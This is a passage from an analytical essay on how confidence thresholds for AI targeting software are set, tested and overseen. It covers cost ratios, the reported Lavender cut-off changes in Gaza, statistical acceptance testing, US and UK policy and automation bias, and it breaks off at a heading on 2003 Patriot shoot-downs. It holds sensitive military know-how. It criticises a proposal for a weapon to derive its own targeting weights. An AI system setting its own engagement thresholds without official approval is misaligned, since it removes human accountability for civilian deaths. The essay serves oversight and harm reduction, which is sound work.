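| 1 in 100 | 10 | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 13 |

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, according to O'Connor, so the middle column covers about a day at that pace. Greater speed leads to more false attacks even if the software is as accurate as the people it helps. If the software lets a staff strike ten times as many targets and halves the error rate, the staff will make five times as many false attacks.

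The total number of errors can also be far from its expected value. If the errors in the example were independent, the total would usually fall between about 110 and 150. But targets often share a source. If 200 of them came from one outdated map, many could be wrong together, and no threshold applied to each target separately would reveal the problem.

A government could limit the expected number of false attacks for the whole campaign. Each attack on a target identified with probability p would use 1 − p of that limit, so an attack at 0.98 would use 0.02. Suppose the limit is ten, and the staff have 500 targets at 0.995, 500 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.98. The first group would use 2.5 and the second 5. The remaining 2.5 would cover 125 targets from the third group, and the staff should choose the most valuable ones.

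This limit also implies how much worse a false attack is than a missed target. If the least valuable target chosen from the third group has a confidence of 0.98, the government is treating a false attack as about 49 times as bad as missing that target. This ratio rises as the allowance shrinks, whereas under the cost formula the ratio stays fixed and the total can grow.

Commanders might treat what is left of such an allowance as permission for doubtful attacks, although the law applies to every attack separately. If the allowance ran out, an air defence crew could be forbidden to protect itself, so self-defence would need separate treatment. The expected number of errors is calculated from the system's own probabilities, so an overconfident system would use up the allowance too slowly. The allowance is worth having only in addition to a minimum confidence for each target, and only if somebody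 compares the expected errors with the real ones.

### Who should choose the number

Kish and colleagues leave the limit on false attacks to "the designer or mission planner", who know very different things. Leap writes that the developer tests the whole system, while the user fields it in surroundings often quite different from the test conditions and cares about each answer as it appears. A developer can report how many errors each threshold produced in tests, but has no special knowledge of how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to avoid missing a launcher.

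A commander knows more about M and D, because they depend on what the target could do that day and whether a drone can stay overhead. But the commander is under pressure to produce results. A lawyer can say when the evidence is too weak for a lawful attack, which sets a minimum threshold, but the law does not supply a ratio between W and M above that minimum. That ratio and the campaign total are political choices about how much civilian harm a country will risk for a military gain, so a minister should make them and answer for them.

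In the most defensible arrangement, the minister approves the ratio, the minimum and any campaign limit after the lawyer has checked that the minimum is lawful. Engineers convert these into a score for each sensor, and do so again whenever they retrain the software. Commanders may raise the threshold freely but need recorded approval from above to lower it. The American rule requiring near certainty for strikes outside active war zones is a precedent, since successive presidents set and altered it.

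Some researchers would have the weapon help set the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon could use simulated scenarios to work out how much weight to give to protecting its own side's forces and to proportionality, and then decide whether to fire. In the paper's invented example, the weapon's classifier identifies armoured vehicles with 85% precision, so about 15 of every 100 vehicles it declares would be something else. If the weapon derives the weights, no official has decided that this error rate is acceptable, and it would be difficult to find anyone who made that decision after an attack on the wrong target.

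### Lavender

According to reports, Israel used a program called Lavender in Gaza, and officers changed its threshold during the war. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. They said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their similarity to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

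According to these officers, about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They found it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers act on the program's results without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the remaining check took about 20 seconds and established only that the person was a man.

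One of the six, a senior officer called B., said the cut-off depended on demand, and that "in a day without targets" they "attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the program marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also began to select police officers and civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian, which published similar claims, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

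The two accounts partly concern different things, since a directive can require an examination that officers under pressure skip. They conflict on whether a predictive program existed, and the best evidence favours +972 Magazine, which obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the military's data science centre. He described software that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decisions. The claim that the threshold fell on days without targets comes mainly from B., and outsiders have no records to check it against.

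Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding supports the officers' concerns about accuracy but does not show where anyone set a threshold.

If the officers are right, the 90% figure could not justify what followed. A sample taken at one threshold shows the accuracy only at that threshold, and lowering it adds people whose identification is more doubtful. In the table of 1,000 invented answers, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces overall accuracy only from 84% to 80%, but 30% of the newly accepted answers are wrong. A commander who judges by overall accuracy will underestimate the danger of each reduction in the threshold.

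The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which employs police officers and civil servants as well as fighters. A person correctly identified in the sample could therefore still be someone the law protects.

A shortage of targets, the reported reason for lowering the cut-off, is not part of the cost formula either. It does not make a false attack less harmful or a junior militant more dangerous. It usually means that the most valuable targets are gone, so M is lower and the threshold should rise. With W at 100, the threshold is 0.91 for a target worth 10 and 0.99 for a target worth 1. One officer argued that junior militants were not worth the time needed to check them, but by the same formula, a target too unimportant to check should usually not be attacked. American commanders could also be tempted to lower the threshold when targets run short. O'Connor cites a report that by July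 2026 the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

The identification threshold is separate from the number of bystanders an army will accept killing, though the two are easy to confuse. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and Steven Feldstein told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that Israel appeared to have lowered its standard for acceptable civilian casualties. The two settings interact. If a strike on the wrong man's home would also kill his family, W has to include them, and the identification threshold should be higher than for a man alone in a field.

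*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the choice of threshold "arguably the point where human involvement is most important". The Lavender accounts support this, because whoever moved the cut-off could add thousands of names at once, while a reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name might catch an occasional mistake.

### Objections to pricing mistakes

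Many people will find it repugnant to give a civilian's death a cost of 100 and a missed launcher a cost of 10. Franc and colleagues raise a technical objection to costs in general, which is that the harms may have no common unit. The usual reply, which is correct, is that every threshold contains a ratio of costs, even if an army refuses to state it. But this does not answer someone who thinks that killing a person who is probably a civilian is wrong whatever the gain, so the fixed minimum has to come from law and morality, with no reference to M. Above that minimum, commanders already compare these harms whenever they decide to wait or to fire.

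A more practical worry, which applies equally to Schmitt and Schauss's formula, is that officers will choose the costs that give the answer they want. If M is 10, reducing W from 100 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.5. Research on other life-and-death decisions offers some help. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order or out of sequence, and reports results for seven cost ratios fixed in advance, corresponding to thresholds from 0.1 to 0.91.

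A targeting staff could do the same and also record the break-even ratio, p/(1 − p). If p is 0.95 for a vehicle, the ratio is 19, so the attack is justified only if a false attack is no more than 19 times as bad as a miss. A commander or an investigator can judge that claim without accepting anyone's values for W and M. The worry remains serious if officers choose W and M for each attack, but much less so if a minister fixed them before the campaign.

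Soldiers complain that strict thresholds move risk from civilians to them, since some of the launchers a force spares will later fire at its troops. The formula includes this harm in M, and it is why the threshold is so much lower in air defence. But the complaint is sound when a force adopts the threshold for waiting and has no means of looking again. Suppose there are 100 vehicles, each with a 0.95 probability of being a launcher, and W is 100 and M is 10. Attacking them all has an expected loss of 500, while taking a second look at them all has a total loss of 100. If no drone is available and the crews leave the vehicles alone, the expected loss is 950, nearly all of it borne by troops within range of the roughly 95 surviving launchers.

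A commander in that position should either obtain more drones or use the threshold of 0.91, if that is above the legal minimum. The commander should not count the danger to the troops in M and then lower the threshold again to protect the force.

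## How to test the threshold before use

A minister may decide that software must mistake fewer than one harmless vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. Testers must then show that the software meets this limit at the chosen threshold, using vehicles that played no part in its development. A few hundred vehicles are too few for this test, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 could easily not appear among them.

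### How many clean trials

Let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without an error support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 1 in 1,000.

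Errors raise the bound quickly:

| Errors seen | Upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 1,000 | about 4,700 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 1,000 | about 7,800 |
| 10 | 5.7 in 1,000 | about 17,000 |

Three errors in 3,000 trials give an observed rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be more than twice that.

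Software has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer whose system fails may therefore fairly blame bad luck, and the remedy is a longer test.

Only harmless vehicles count as trials when testers measure the false alarm rate. A test with 1,500 launchers and 1,500 trucks provides 1,500 trials, however many images it contains. The false alarm limit may need to be stricter than 1 in 1,000. If launchers are 1% of the vehicles and the software detects 90% of them, its false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 11,000 for 99% of its declarations to be right. Supporting that rate takes about 33,000 trials with no false alarms.

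### What counts as one trial

A drone that films one parked truck for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images, but they are close to a single trial. If the software gets the first frame right, it will probably get the rest right too. A rough correction is

effective trials = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here N is the number of images, m is the number of images of each vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. With 30 trucks, 100 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. A test with no errors would then support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 20.

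Repeated images of the same vehicle are still useful, because they show whether the software labels it consistently. Suppose the software labels 97% of vehicles correctly from a single image, but only 85% correctly in every one of ten slightly different images. If it always failed on the same vehicles, the two figures would be equal. The gap means that the software labels many vehicles correctly in some images but not in others, which a test with one image of each vehicle would not reveal.

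An ordinary classifier always gives the same image the same score, but a drone never takes the same image twice. If each look at a truck had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false declaration, 50 looks would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. Testers should therefore show the system each vehicle from many slightly different positions and count the vehicle as a failure if any view produces a false declaration that the system would act on.

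Wrong reference labels also limit what the test can show. If analysts mislabel one vehicle in 200, a test of 3,000 vehicles contains about 15 bad labels, five times the number of errors that a system at the maximum allowed error rate would make. Rechecking every apparent error will correct some of these labels, but it will miss cases where the analyst and the software made the same mistake.

### Separate trials for separate conditions

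Testers divide the trials by operating conditions, meaning the state of the sensor, the target and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues list what a radar recogniser should cope with, including unfamiliar imaging conditions, other sensors, changes in a target's pose, partly hidden targets and jamming. A plan with only two sensors, five kinds of terrain, and vehicles either in the open or partly hidden has 20 combinations, so at 3,000 clean trials per combination it needs 60,000 trials.

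The division matters because a good average can hide a high error rate in one condition. Suppose the software makes no errors in 19 of the conditions and 60 in the last. Its overall error rate is 60 in 60,000, or 1 in 1,000, but in the last condition it is wrong once in every 50 trials. The US Air Force program had performed well in the conditions its developers knew, but it was right about a quarter of the time after the sensor and angle changed.

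Even 60,000 trials are too few to be 95% confident about all 20 claims together. Each claim has a 5% chance of passing when the true rate is right at the limit, so if all 20 were at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 6,000 clean trials per claim, or 120,000 in total.

Few forces could run that many real trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Engineers can run fewer trials if they fit a statistical model that uses results from one condition to predict errors in similar ones. This method assumes that errors change gradually between conditions, which is doubtful for a network that has learned to recognise vehicles partly from the ground around them.

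A safer way to reduce testing is to approve the software for fewer conditions. A force could test the four conditions it expects to meet first, using 12,000 trials, and program the system to abstain in the other 16. Alternatively, it could run 300 trials in each of the 20 conditions and claim only that the error rate is below 1 in 100. In that case, commanders would have to treat a declaration as a reason to look more closely and require other evidence before an attack.

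### Civilian vehicles in realistic numbers

A test also needs the civilian vehicles that resemble targets. Testers need a realistic mix to predict the overall false alarm rate, but such a mix contains too few of the rarer vehicles to measure their error rates well. If ambulances are 0.5% of the traffic, 3,000 vehicles will include about 15. Even if the system makes no errors on those 15, the upper bound on its error rate for ambulances is 18%.

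The solution is to test many more of the rare vehicles than the roads contain, then weight the results by how common each type is. Suppose crane trucks are 5% of the harmless vehicles in a district and the software mistakes 4% of them for launchers. For the other 95%, the error rate is 0.02%. The weighted false alarm rate is

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.02% = 0.219%

More than 90% of the false alarms come from the crane trucks. A test without them would have measured a false alarm rate of 0.02%, about a tenth of the true rate. The report to the commander should give both the weighted rate and the rate for each type, since the risk to crane drivers may be unacceptable even when the average is tolerable.

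The weights have to come from recent traffic counts in the place where the force will use the software. Traffic changes in wartime, as when a relief convoy arrives or families leave in overloaded trucks, so testers should recalculate the average with several plausible mixes of vehicles. They can do this without new trials if they recorded the results by vehicle type.

### Where simulated images help and mislead

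Simulation can cheaply test the software on vehicles that a force is unlikely to gather, such as thousands of different crane trucks in the snow, or may not have at all, such as a new enemy launcher. It can also show them from every angle. It is particularly good for finding failures. If the software mistakes a simulated fuel truck for a launcher when the truck's hose is extended, testers can borrow a real fuel truck and see whether the software makes the same mistake.

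A clean simulated test is much weaker evidence. Sixty thousand simulated trials give a tight bound on the error rate in the simulation, but running more of them cannot reveal a mistake in the simulation. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, networks trained on unaltered simulated radar images of ten vehicles were only 11–26% accurate on real images, when guessing would have given 10%. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised accuracy to 73–92%. But the researchers chose the amount of noise by trying different levels on real images, and without those images they would not have known that the original networks had failed.

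Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by recreating a few hundred real scenes in the simulator and running the software on both versions. If the software makes mistakes in the same scenes, the simulation is a useful guide to similar conditions. If it fails in different scenes, simulated trials should not count towards the 3,000 trials.

### Keeping the final test separate

The organisation that runs the final test should collect the images itself and keep them from the developer. A developer who has seen them can tune the software to them without intending to cheat. Rainey and colleagues openly state that they chose their noise level using part of the real collection on which they later reported accuracy. Reusing the images did no harm in a study of how networks behave, but in an acceptance test it would make the software look better than it is.

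Repeated attempts make it more likely that software will pass by chance. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without an error. If a developer submits 20 such versions and testers run each on a different set of images, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, although none is better than the others. Testers should therefore record every attempt and use new images after a failure.

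Engineers also need to fix the threshold before the test. If they may choose it after seeing the results, they can set it just above the highest-scoring false alarm and report no false alarms. The bound of 3/n then no longer applies, because it assumes that the results did not influence the rule for counting errors. Before anyone opens the test images, the written plan should state the threshold, the limit, the conditions and what counts as an error.

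A test of the recogniser alone also leaves out its users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for testing people and machine together, because ordinary model evaluations reveal little about what happens under time pressure in a military hierarchy. At least some final trials should therefore have a trained crew use the software with the time and information they would have in battle, and count the crew's false attacks as well as the software's false declarations.

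### Certifying a threshold

Fixing one threshold in advance can waste detections. A cautious choice may pass easily when a slightly lower one would have found more launchers and still met the limit. Statistical risk control lets testers choose from the data without losing the guarantee:

1. Before seeing any results, testers set the highest false alarm rate they will accept and list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
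2. They run the software on labelled vehicles that engineers have not used for training or calibration.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, they calculate the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate.
4. They move down the list until the bound exceeds the limit, then certify the last threshold that passed.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented trials on harmless vehicles, with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

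| Threshold | False alarms | Upper bound per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.30 | pass |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.63 | pass |
| 0.97 | 4 | 0.92 | pass, and certified |
| 0.96 | 5 | 1.05 | fail, so testing stops |
| 0.95 | 9 | 1.57 | not considered |

An engineer who looked only at observed rates would have lowered the threshold to 0.95, where nine false alarms in 10,000 is still below 1 in 1,000.

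Testing several thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because the order is fixed. Testers can certify a threshold that is too loose only if they first wrongly pass the strictest of the too-loose thresholds on the list. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many thresholds come after it.

Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that the vehicles in the field resemble those in the test. The certificate in this example covers the false alarm rate, which does not depend on the base rate, so the staff still have to calculate the precision for their district. The certificate does not cover misses either, so software with a certified threshold of 0.97 may still be of little use if it finds only 30% of the launchers.

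### Testing again after an update

Retraining can change a network's errors even if the design and the training images stay the same. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With the best noise setting, accuracy on real images ranged from 73% to 92%. A force that tested the most accurate network and then fielded a retrained copy might get one that made more than three times as many errors.

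Some engineers argue that a new version should need fewer trials if the previous one passed 60,000, and that a Bayesian calculation can give credit for the earlier evidence. This is reasonable when an update changes the map display or the radio link but not the network. The argument is much weaker for a retrained network, because the 50 networks were more alike than most successive versions would be and still differed by 19 percentage points.

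Testers can reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new versions of the software on the same sealed images and examining every vehicle for which the results differ. But each round gives the developer some information about those images, even if only that the software passed. The testers should therefore replace part of the set each time with new material, including confirmed records from combat if the force has them.

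A change to the threshold alone is simpler to test. Raising it cannot create new false alarms, so testers only have to measure how many more targets the software misses. Lowering it requires new evidence of safety. If an urgent update arrives before the tests are complete, the force can keep using the old version or limit the new one to suggesting where to look.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

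The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt, whichever purchasing route a programme follows. After the first operational test, the armed services must test further changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. They must also watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing. These duties cover much of good statistical practice.

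The directive contains no numerical error limit. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. A senior official oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive does not state any. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI parts. For the AI, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include reliability but do not specify a rate.

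Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Whether a missile needs it depends on how specifically a person has chosen the target. If a crew selects a particular formation of tanks and launches a missile at it, the missile counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt. A missile sent to find any T-72 in an area would count as autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific enough group under the directive. Air defence systems that intercept incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are usually exempt too. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the approval requirement if there is an urgent military need.

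A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new approval, which is the right principle for retrained software. It is hard to tell how the Pentagon applies this principle. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still disclosing little about its use of the directive in June 2026.

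These rules may not apply at all to software that proposes targets to a staff. The directive covers only weapon systems, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify targets and bring them to an operator's attention. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still leave out tools that only produce target lists for an officer to approve. If the officer has little time to check the list, such a tool can cause as many false attacks as one that fires by itself, so it needs the same tests of its error rate.

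The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The memorandum sets no error limit either, but it called for standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, and for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

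Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the rush to deploy would weaken testing. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks based on recommendations from AI decision tools. The memorandum gives some grounds for concern because it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without specifying which barriers are necessary. It also requires rigorous testing, and a yearly review could help keep the retesting rules current as the software changes.

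### Guidance and the people to apply it

The US Department of Defense has published more detailed instructions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests during development. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. Neither document is likely to set a single error limit for every system, because each has to cover very different kinds of AI. A numerical limit fits better in each programme's own requirements, which the public seldom sees.

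The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which should check the results, has shrunk. Congress created the post in 1983, after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, to get independent assessments. Directive 3000.09 makes the director responsible for operational testing standards and for judging whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them.

In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, to cut civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation it funds, was doing for the office (CBS News,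 *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*). The watchdog group POGO counted 99 programmes removed from the office's oversight list (*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*).

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Fast-track purchases are the most at risk of going without this oversight. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one such route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The armed services run their own trials, so this doesn't show that any particular recogniser went into service untested, but it does mean that fewer outsiders will check whether 3,000 images came from 3,000 vehicles or from 30.

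### Britain, weapons reviews and the UN

Britain's general policy for military AI, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Project teams are expected to provide evidence throughout a system's life that the system is safe and reliable enough for its intended use. The policy seems to leave the required error rate to each project. This is sensible for a policy that also covers office software, but it means the strictness of a targeting test depends on whoever writes that project's requirements.

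Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also binds Britain. It requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no test method, sets no error limit and does not require states to publish their conclusions. But a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective is unlawful, so a reviewer assessing a missile with its own recogniser needs to know how often the recogniser picks the wrong object.

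Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on its threshold. A missile that might be lawful against tanks in a desert at 0.99 might be indiscriminate near a town at 0.7. A useful review would therefore specify the software version, threshold and conditions it approves. Whether a retrained network counts as a "new" weapon under the protocol is open to argument. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its directive is clearer on this point. It requires a legal review when a military service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

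International rules specifically for autonomous weapons are still some way off. Governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. A group of government experts has been working on a draft, known as the "rolling text", since 2024.

Governments have not agreed on a final text, so no international error limit is in force. A single worldwide figure is unlikely and would probably be a mistake, because a parked launcher and an incoming missile need very different thresholds. Negotiators could more realistically require each state to set a numerical limit for each weapon and use, test it separately in every approved condition, and give the results to the lawyers who carry out its article 36 review.

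## How operators use the machine's confidence

People who check a recogniser's declarations also make mistakes. How much the recogniser helps them depends on how often they would be wrong without it and how they use its confidence score.

### How often people are wrong on their own

Larry Lewis, an analyst of US military operations, produced the best-known estimates of misidentification's role in civilian casualties in Afghanistan. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which he wrote for the US Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties there. His 2018 report for CNA, a research organisation, attributes to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

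Many of those mistakes occurred when troops thought they were defending themselves. In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province who had come under attack every day for a week saw people digging on a nearby ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four.

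Estimates for the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria are much lower. For the New York Times investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties and visited many of the sites.

| Evidence | What it counts | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Afghanistan | Civilian casualties caused by US forces | about 50% |
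| Pentagon records, Iraq and Syria | Cases the military judged credible | 4% |
| New York Times site visits | Incidents | 17% |
| New York Times site visits | Deaths and injuries | nearly a third |

In Afghanistan, troops on the ground often fired at people who seemed about to attack, and soldiers or police could sometimes reach the scene and learn whom they had hit. In Iraq and Syria, few American troops could do that. Lewis and a colleague warned in a footnote to a 2018 military study that reports from such a campaign would systematically undercount misidentification. If the military records a dead farmer as a fighter, its figures omit the mistake. The higher share at the sites reporters visited supports this explanation, though they could not reach every site.

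Misidentification is also only one cause of civilian casualties. At the sites the Times visited, failure to notice civilians at all accounted for nearly three quarters of the deaths and injuries. Software that identified every target correctly would not have protected civilians no one had noticed, such as a family asleep in the next room.

These figures divide misidentifications by the number of harmful incidents or casualties, so they are not error rates. Comparing a person with a recogniser would require dividing that person's misidentifications by everything they examined, including the people and vehicles they correctly left alone.

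In a virtual reality experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) asked 36 US soldiers to judge from the camouflage pattern alone whether a soldier walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. They analysed results from 29 of the participants, who were wrong 27% of the time when the pattern was clear and 48% of the time, close to chance, when it was an almost even blend of the two sides' patterns.

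These rates apply to people in uniform, and a parked launcher might be easier or harder to recognise. The researchers also awarded points to encourage quick decisions, and the soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average. An analyst who could watch a vehicle for an hour would presumably do better.

Workload also matters. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured volunteers' hit and false alarm rates at four levels of workload as they classified tracks by speed, altitude, identification response and other data. At higher workloads, they could skip steps or run out of time. The researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This is reasonable in an experiment, but it may remove the people most like an overwhelmed crew.

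At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. Khan attributes many of the mistakes to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory in Syria concluded that white bags in a walled compound held ammonium nitrate. It bombed a truck from the compound, saw what it thought were secondary explosions, and used them to justify striking three buildings. A military review found that the apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building and that the compound was probably a cotton gin.

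### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. An officer may approve an attack on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher, or overlook an ambulance because the software did not mark it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's answer even when it is more reliable than one's own.

A good record encourages automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A force that buys a better recogniser may therefore make its reviewers more prone to this bias. If the software is wrong once in 100 declarations, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99 times and get little practice at catching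 errors.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are especially prone to either bias. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify an aircraft, gave them advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst with high or low stated confidence, and let them change their answers. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.

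Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the cadets all attended one American academy, the public sample came from nine countries, and people who choose a military career may differ from others before any training. The cadets also made their choices in a survey, for a small amount of course credit, rather than in combat.

Low stated confidence can make people more careful. In an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low stated confidence made people trust the system less, agree with it less and take longer to decide. High confidence raised trust only slightly. If the same happens in targeting, a low score will usefully slow down an analyst studying a parked vehicle, but it could also delay an air defence crew that has no time to spare.

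This caution depends on the score falling when the software is likely to be wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes experiments where people identified American cities from photographs with help from an AI that could be over- or underconfident. Without help, they were right 65.1% of the time. If they always followed an assistant that displayed 90% confidence but was right 50% of the time, their accuracy would fall. It would have fallen much further with the US Air Force program that was 90% confident and about 25% accurate.

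How much someone should rely on the software also depends on how good their own judgement is. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) therefore studies people's confidence in their own judgement as well as the AI's confidence. A tired analyst who is wrongly certain that a vehicle is a launcher may ignore a low confidence score from the software.

### Soldiers with an uncertain display

In some trials, Gardony and colleagues added a simulated threat estimate above the approaching figure, running from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". One version showed the estimate as a partly filled horizontal bar, and the other as a number of filled dots out of ten. The researchers expected both displays to reduce errors. They expected the dots to work better because earlier research had suggested that people understand frequencies, such as eight out of ten, better than percentages.

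They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, but the displays seemed to change which mistakes soldiers made with distant figures. The table gives their estimates for figures in clear camouflage.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | No estimate | 10% | 34% |
| 50 metres | Bar | 10% | 27% |
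| 50 metres | Dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 metres | No estimate | 18% | 38% |
| 75 metres | Bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 metres | Dots | 33% | 37% |

Without a threat estimate, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, probably because they had been trained to avoid friendly fire. They stayed cautious at 50 metres, where they could see the camouflage better. At 75 metres they lost that caution when they had either display, and the share of wrong "enemy" answers roughly doubled. In combat, those answers could lead to attacks on friendly soldiers.

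The researchers conclude that people trust the machine more when they cannot see well. This is plausible, and it is worrying because the recogniser may also be less accurate when the view is poor. In this experiment, the estimate was least accurate when the figure first appeared and improved as it approached, so soldiers who answered within a few seconds were using it when it was close to its least accurate. But with only 29 soldiers the estimates are uncertain, and a larger experiment is needed to test the doubling.

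### The Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

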